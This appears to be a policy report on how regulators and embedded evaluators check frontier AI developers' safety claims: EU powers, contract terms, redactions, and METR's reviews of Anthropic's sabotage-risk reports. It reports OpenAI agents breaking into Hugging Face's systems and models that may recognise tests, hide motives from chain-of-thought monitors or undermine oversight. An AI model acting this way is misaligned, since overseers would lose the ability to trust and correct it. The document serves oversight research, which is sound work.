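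Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model with systemic risk in the EU. The report explains why they consider the risk acceptable and gives the evidence. They also send their framework. They may not redact either document for the AI Office unless national security law requires it, so they can't withhold a passage from the regulator because it contains a trade secret.

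The public sees much less. Signatories publish summarised versions of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards. They may not have to publish a summary of a model's report if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. California's law is stricter on this point because it requires large developers to publish a framework and a summary for each new frontier model.

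Officials and the experts they appoint have a legal duty to protect trade secrets and source code, and may ask only for what they strictly need. They also have powers that no American state has written into its AI safety law. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then give access to the model through its ordinary software interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

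A company that supplies false information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how much it has used them. A request for documents can remain confidential, so the lack of a well-known case would not show whether the Commission has been active. Europeans therefore depend on officials who have the right to see the evidence but don't routinely publish their conclusions.

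### What documents, interviews and model access can establish

Suppose a regulator wants to check a company's claim that a monitor caught 95 of 100 simulated attacks. With the company's documents, it can see whether the public summary matches the internal report, whether the figures add up, and whether the right people approved the release under the company's own framework. By reading the unredacted text, it can also judge whether a redaction was justified. But it can't easily tell whether the attacks were realistic, or whether the company ran an earlier test it never wrote up.

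The regulator could ask the engineer who designed the test which attacks the team rejected and why, and ask colleagues whether they objected to the result. It could also use interviews to find out which other documents to request. Staff may forget, or protect their employer, so interviews are most useful when the regulator can question several people separately and compare their answers with the records.

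A regulator with access to the model and its monitor can test the claim directly, and may not need many attempts. If the true detection rate were 70%, the monitor would have less than a 1% chance of catching 19 or more of 20 fresh attacks. This assumes that the attacks are independent and about as hard as the ones the company claims to have tried. Access to the model alone would not be enough, because the claim is about the monitor. The model may also behave differently if it detects the test.

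California and New York receive summaries, which are the weakest form of evidence. Their attorneys general could obtain documents and testimony in a lawsuit, but only after finding grounds to act. Illinois law gives the auditor a right to materials but does not mention interviews or tests of the model. The EU has the strongest powers on paper, because it can both obtain documents and examine the model. Its rules for general-purpose models provide for a "structured dialogue" with the company but do not mention a power to compel interviews with individual employees.

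Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine some models before release under voluntary agreements with leading developers rather than under such laws. Their technical staff can run their own tests, so they can learn things that a quarterly summary would not include. But a developer can refuse access or offer it on narrower terms, and neither body can stop a release.

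### The White House's private testing framework

In the United States, the rules for government testing have become confidential. On 4 August 2026, the news site Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for the voluntary testing of frontier models. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) lists what the public would not learn: which companies the framework covers, which ones the White House has invited, what criteria the evaluators use, and which "trusted partners" can get early access to the models.

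A month earlier, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that both technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government was telling them, and that civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating their work.

Londoño works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally wary of regulation. He argues that the point of an outside evaluation is to let people know whether a developer's safety claims are sound. If the criteria or the evaluators are secret, the result could reflect political favour or hostility toward the developer. He cites the administration's export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case that raises suspicion of hostility. He also asks whether a company could still be held liable for a false safety claim if the government had approved the model.

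He does not quote an official reason for the secrecy. He accepts that some details should stay classified because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no such reason to withhold the definition of a "covered model" or the evaluation criteria. His argument is persuasive for the definition, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing which models the government tests. It is less clear for the criteria, because publishing a general standard is harmless but a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them.

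A confidential test can still find a flaw that the developer then fixes, so Londoño goes too far in concluding that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But the secrecy means the public can't give a company credit for passing. There is no clear record that the White House has released the framework since August, so customers can't read the standard a developer is citing when it announces that it has completed the government's tests.

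## The terms on which outside evaluators get access

Some developers let outside evaluators test their models and inspect their records. These evaluators usually have more technical skill than investors and can see more than the summaries that California and New York collect. But Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so for now evaluators mostly get access only if the developer agrees. Their contract with the developer determines what they can examine and publish.

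A contract can make a reassuring report misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an evaluator is checking the claim that a monitor caught 95 of 100 simulated attacks. Under the contract, the developer could limit the evaluator to one product where the monitor works well, or remove the paragraph about the five missed attacks from the report. Readers who don't know about these limits will trust the result too much.

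### How contract terms can weaken a finding

The scope of an evaluation is the set of questions, models and dates it covers. In November 2025 OpenAI described its outside testing as open-ended, with teams using their own methods, but each project concerned a particular capability. Most outside testing also took place shortly before release, on a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has an interest in the argument because it wants to do more of this work itself. But its main example supports the argument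 well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Even with the right scope, an evaluator may get too little time or incomplete data. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If the contract had held them to two days, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts. They also had to notice the gaps, which is hard for an evaluator without an independent list of what records exist.

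Companies supervise evaluators to stop them taking secrets to rivals. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. An escort can see which files interest the evaluators, giving the company time to prepare an explanation. Employees may also say less in front of a colleague, and evaluators can't easily show a puzzling result to an expert elsewhere.

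The choice of interviewees can matter as much as the questions. Suppose 100 employees worked on or near the monitor, and five know that the team dropped the hardest attacks from the test. An evaluator who interviews ten of the 100 at random has a 42% chance of reaching at least one who knows. If the company picks the ten interviewees, the chance may be zero, even if everyone answers honestly.

Publication rights determine which results the public sees. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, six favourable and four unfavourable, and the companies block half of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews and two unfavourable ones, so 75% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 60% of all ten. Readers could allow for this if they knew that ten reviews had taken place, which is a good reason to announce a review before anyone knows its outcome. A right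 to block reports can also affect those that are published, because an evaluator may soften a conclusion to get it approved.

A company can control which non-public information appears in a report without controlling the report's conclusion. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. In May, METR also published its view that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had given METR the access it needed to reach that view.

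Redactions, however, can leave readers with a conclusion and little evidence for it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, covers METR's November study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR said Anthropic's redactions had limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a road map" for going faster.

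A redaction does more harm when the evaluator can't disclose it. After the July pilot, OpenAI received a full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. If the summary doesn't mention some part of the monitoring system, a reader can't tell whether the researchers never examined it or found a flaw and OpenAI redacted the finding. METR had better terms when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. METR read the unredacted text and published its own assessment of the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

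### The argument over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, Reuters reported that month, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

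The sides also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on one company and less able to compare its safeguards with a rival's. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so neither can have applied such a ban to whole organisations, though individual researchers may still face one.

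Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

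Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the negotiations, but it also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic confirmed part of the account when it acknowledged seeking approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's reply did not specify how it defines confidential information. If the definition covers everything an evaluator learns on site, a right to redact is nearly as strong as a right to approve. OpenAI's statement about disclosing redactions is inconsistent with the July pilot, although METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

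### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company is creating three tiers of evaluators, which Reuters described the same day. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises what each evaluator will examine, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements in more detail. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through its training.

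| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | A narrow question, such as the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | Depends on the evaluator | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
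| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, office space and internal systems for six people | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff, for six people over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
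| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers work inside OpenAI and analyse the models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Public report to follow |
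| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after the later stages of training | OpenAI's tests | Public report to follow |

METR appears twice in the table, on very different terms. It can look at practices across the company at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it can set its own priorities but, for now, only within one training run. If METR reported no serious problems at either company, that would therefore mean more at Anthropic.

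Even at Anthropic's top tier of access, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Excluding customer data seems reasonable. Legal privilege could cover a lot, because a company whose lawyers run an incident investigation may be able to claim privilege over much of what they find. Architecture matters for some safety questions. For example, an evaluator judging whether a model's written reasoning reveals its plans would want to know whether the architecture lets the model do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

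UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, lists the same three categories among those Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. It adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, and that the company compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in large banks. However, Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks can't choose their examiners.

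Apollo's agreement centres on four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine oversight, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This design is useful because evidence could disprove the claims. But the agreement covers only specific models and periods, so a favourable verdict on the third claim would not mean that no OpenAI model had ever tried to undermine oversight.

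According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may have trouble enforcing this promise, since an unfavourable document can also contain trade secrets, and only OpenAI knows why it withheld one.

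### What Apollo can do with a conversation

The most unusual term concerns what employees tell Apollo. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo explained that it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. (Mowshowitz is the blogger cited earlier as thezvi.)

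Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team removed the hardest attacks from a test. Apollo could search OpenAI's code for the deleted attacks and publish the finding if it found them. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that it had requested an attestation and not received one, but it probably couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

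There is a case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct an error before an evaluator publishes it. But the rule most restricts information that people rarely write down, such as whether a manager ignored an objection or hurried a test to meet a release date. If only a few people knew a fact, OpenAI may also be able to work out which employee talked when it is asked to attest to it. And a refusal is ambiguous, because the claim could be false, true but secret, or one that OpenAI hasn't had time to check.

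OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

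### Does OpenAI's access match its pledge?

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's proposal in September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She compared the arrangement to being an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues.

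Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented them as a way to meet its obligations under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes he is wrong. He thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators and worthwhile questions, and deserves some credit because nobody forced it to act.

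OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that this is a first phase, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

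The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI may be giving evaluators some materials that many employees never see, such as early checkpoints and training data, but an ordinary employee can read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without permission. Evaluators lack that access, which matters because people often learn from messages and chance conversations about problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. OpenAI's reply reasonably defends starting small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more two months earlier.

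### What evaluators asked for

Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. Reuters says more than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators want independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The most progress has been on control of findings. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, and Apollo can publish an unfavourable conclusion about OpenAI. The announced terms contain less about retaliation. A developer can punish an evaluator for a critical report by not renewing the contract, and outsiders might never learn why.

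Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The last condition gets less attention than whether evaluators can publish. An evaluator with full access and editorial freedom could still publish a warning weeks after the company released the model. To avoid this, a contract could require the company to respond to the evaluator's findings in writing before release. The evaluator still could not block the release, but there would be a record that the company knew about the warning.

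On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It secured some of this at Anthropic the next day. In Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would disclose the "scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. Apollo calls a similar right to disclose limitations "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. A company can grant this right without giving up trade secrets. Disclosure also makes every other restriction less misleading, because readers who know what the evaluator couldn't see can give its findings less weight.

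Evaluators differ in how they work and whom they serve, which makes a single standard hard to write. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) accepts that their disclosure norms differ as a result, but tries to set out reporting principles for all evaluators, from developers to government agencies. Shared principles would make it easier to compare a METR report with an Apollo one.

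### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose another way to show readers how far to trust an evaluation. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, an auditor needs more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Outlook in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
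| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks, with few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, in enough depth to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Access should grow with the level and can include the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, decision records, and staff interviews. For the monitor, an AAL-1 auditor might run fresh attacks on it and otherwise rely on the company's account of how it uses the monitor. An AAL-2 auditor might also examine internal records to see whether the monitor covers all the company's models, and interview the people who designed the test. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be sure that the company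 had not hidden an unmonitored model or a second set of records. Nobody knows how to do this yet, partly because an outsider would need a way to account for all of a company's computers.

By these definitions, METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, because it covers practices across the company and draws on internal systems. OpenAI's agreements are harder to place because they let Apollo and METR examine checkpoints and training records in considerable depth, which goes beyond AAL-1, but not the company as a whole. Readers could miss this important difference if an evaluator published the level without describing the scope.

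Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to give auditors access while protecting secrets. A company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises under a strict NDA, or use an AI system to summarise information that it can't share directly. Such a system could search OpenAI's Slack messages for discussion of a failed test without showing the evaluator the rest of the messages. But if OpenAI ran the search, the evaluator would need a way to check that the results were complete.

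An audit can also go out of date, sometimes within days, when a company changes its model or software. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when any of them stops being true. For instance, if a developer doubled the number of agents its monitor watched, the detection rate measured before the change would no longer be valid.

### Who pays the evaluator

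METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to Boston 25 News. Companies give it model access and free usage, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. An unpaid evaluator can therefore still lose these benefits by offending a developer. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

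Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These ties are in tension with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

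Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is open to question. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research bars its staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. That rule covers employees' own financial interests, but not an organisation's need to keep a client.

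Anthropic agrees that the present system is unsatisfactory. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks the money for Accenture's work should come from a pool or from governments, and that it will pay Accenture directly only because neither source exists yet. With a pool, several developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would hire the evaluators.

The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where the law required many factories to have an annual environmental audit but let each factory choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with a different system at 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.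 Independent teams later repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Their more honest audits also led factories to reduce their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

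The experiment is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, but it can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It is also hard to apply to AI. The Gujarat auditors measured physical quantities against a fixed legal limit, so a second team could easily check their work. An evaluator judging whether a model might undermine oversight has no such limit to apply, and two competent teams could disagree. Gujarat also had a regulator that received the audits and could punish polluters, and it had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

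A central fund to pay AI evaluators would work better if it also assigned them and made developers accept standard terms of access. The auditors in Gujarat could measure the smoke but often reported false numbers, whereas an honest AI evaluator may miss a problem because the company chose the interviewees or withheld the records. If a fund paid METR but OpenAI could decide what METR saw, METR would still have a reason to keep OpenAI happy.

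Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same checkpoint, under the same confidentiality terms, and publish only how often the results matched. Illinois will still let each developer choose its own auditor, so it has so far copied less of the Gujarat system than it could have.

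## What confidential reviews found and how much readers could check

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments using evidence that the public has not seen, and has published a verdict each time. Readers could check most of the first review, in October 2025, but had to take much more of the November 2026 assessment on trust. The later assessment covered the speed of Anthropic's research, where the best evidence about risk is also the information competitors would most want.

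### The first review, October 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions a model takes on its own that help bring about a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. It claimed that the models were unreliable at complex tasks and could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them. It also thought they were unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

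METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic supplied: the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR had about two months to study this material and ask for more.

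METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that had to be true for the argument to work. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

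A follow-up question from METR led to a correction that an outsider with only the public version of the report could not have prompted. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it gives an answer. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

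METR could do less to check whether Anthropic was telling the truth, and a company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. By the time it published, it had interviewed one and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not match what the monitors looked for. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which measure how much more computing power one model would have needed than another if training methods had stayed the same.

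Anthropic redacted a small amount of text, covering technical details of how it trains models and filters their data, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers know the rest of the text is intact.

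METR thought the published evidence for Opus 4 was strong enough to support the conclusion. For Opus 4.1, it relied on redacted information about how the two models differed, so readers had to trust METR. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad motives without putting them into words. METR based this partly on the unpublished checklist answers. Readers later got part of that evidence when the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5, described how Anthropic had dealt with the training pressure.

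METR also found that the report itself did not explain how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, were too complex for Opus 4. Whether they are too complex probably depends on the company's precautions, and METR warned that without any, even current models might conceivably succeed. Readers would need to know something about the safety architecture to judge this.

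An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Readers could see the remaining disagreements but learned little about those settled in private. Under their mutual NDA, Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes.

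### Two weaker arguments in 2026

METR handled revisions more openly the following year. Anthropic gave it a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and a revised version dated 3 March. METR published a review of each and recommended the review of the February version because it covered the report as METR first received it. If an evaluator publishes only its opinion of the corrected text, outsiders can't tell that the company first relied on a weaker argument.

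METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of these as tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so similar behaviour may have gone undetected.

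METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was available to anyone, but only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have helped anyone decide beforehand whether the release was safe.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. According to METR, the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

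Small surveys are particularly bad at ruling things out. Suppose 20 randomly chosen researchers answer, none of them thinks the model could do their job, and all of them are right. The model might still be able to replace as many as 14% of researchers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that someone who saw only the summary would have been unlikely to notice.

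METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. On this question, a reader would have learned more from METR's tests than from the risk report.

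The report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with Anthropic. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out, so Anthropic's decisions about what to withhold got less scrutiny than they had for the redacted 2025 report.

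### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), considers the possibility that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if models speed up the work of building better models. According to the May review, Anthropic had overlooked this possibility.

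METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, lists the data they saw, including figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the acceleration, and its forecasts for future models. METR called this access unprecedented. It had grown a great deal since 2025, when METR held only one interview.

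Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The most precise evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

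The interval is too narrow because it doesn't include all the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made different analysis choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is outside the interval. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

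METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In interviews and informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR found such answers hard to interpret. People may simply overestimate how much AI helps them. But both figures could also be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. Let s be the share of the work that AI makes 12 times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up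 is then

1 / (1 − s + s/12),

which equals 2 when s is about 55%. The remaining 45% would then become the limit. Even if AI did its share instantly, the overall pace could rise only to 2.2 times, unless AI also took over some of the remaining work.

How much faster Anthropic can go therefore depends on which parts of the work are still slow and whether AI can help with them. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not very confident in this finding, because its understanding had changed several times as it got more detailed information. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't judge this finding, which is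 one of the most important for what happens next.

### Publishing the conclusion without the evidence

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted the full report, which was about 100 pages long, removing a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that this evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

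METR distinguishes publishing a conclusion from what it calls transparency of evidence, which lets readers weigh the evidence themselves, compare it with other sources, and reach a different conclusion. METR said that its assessment did not achieve this. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

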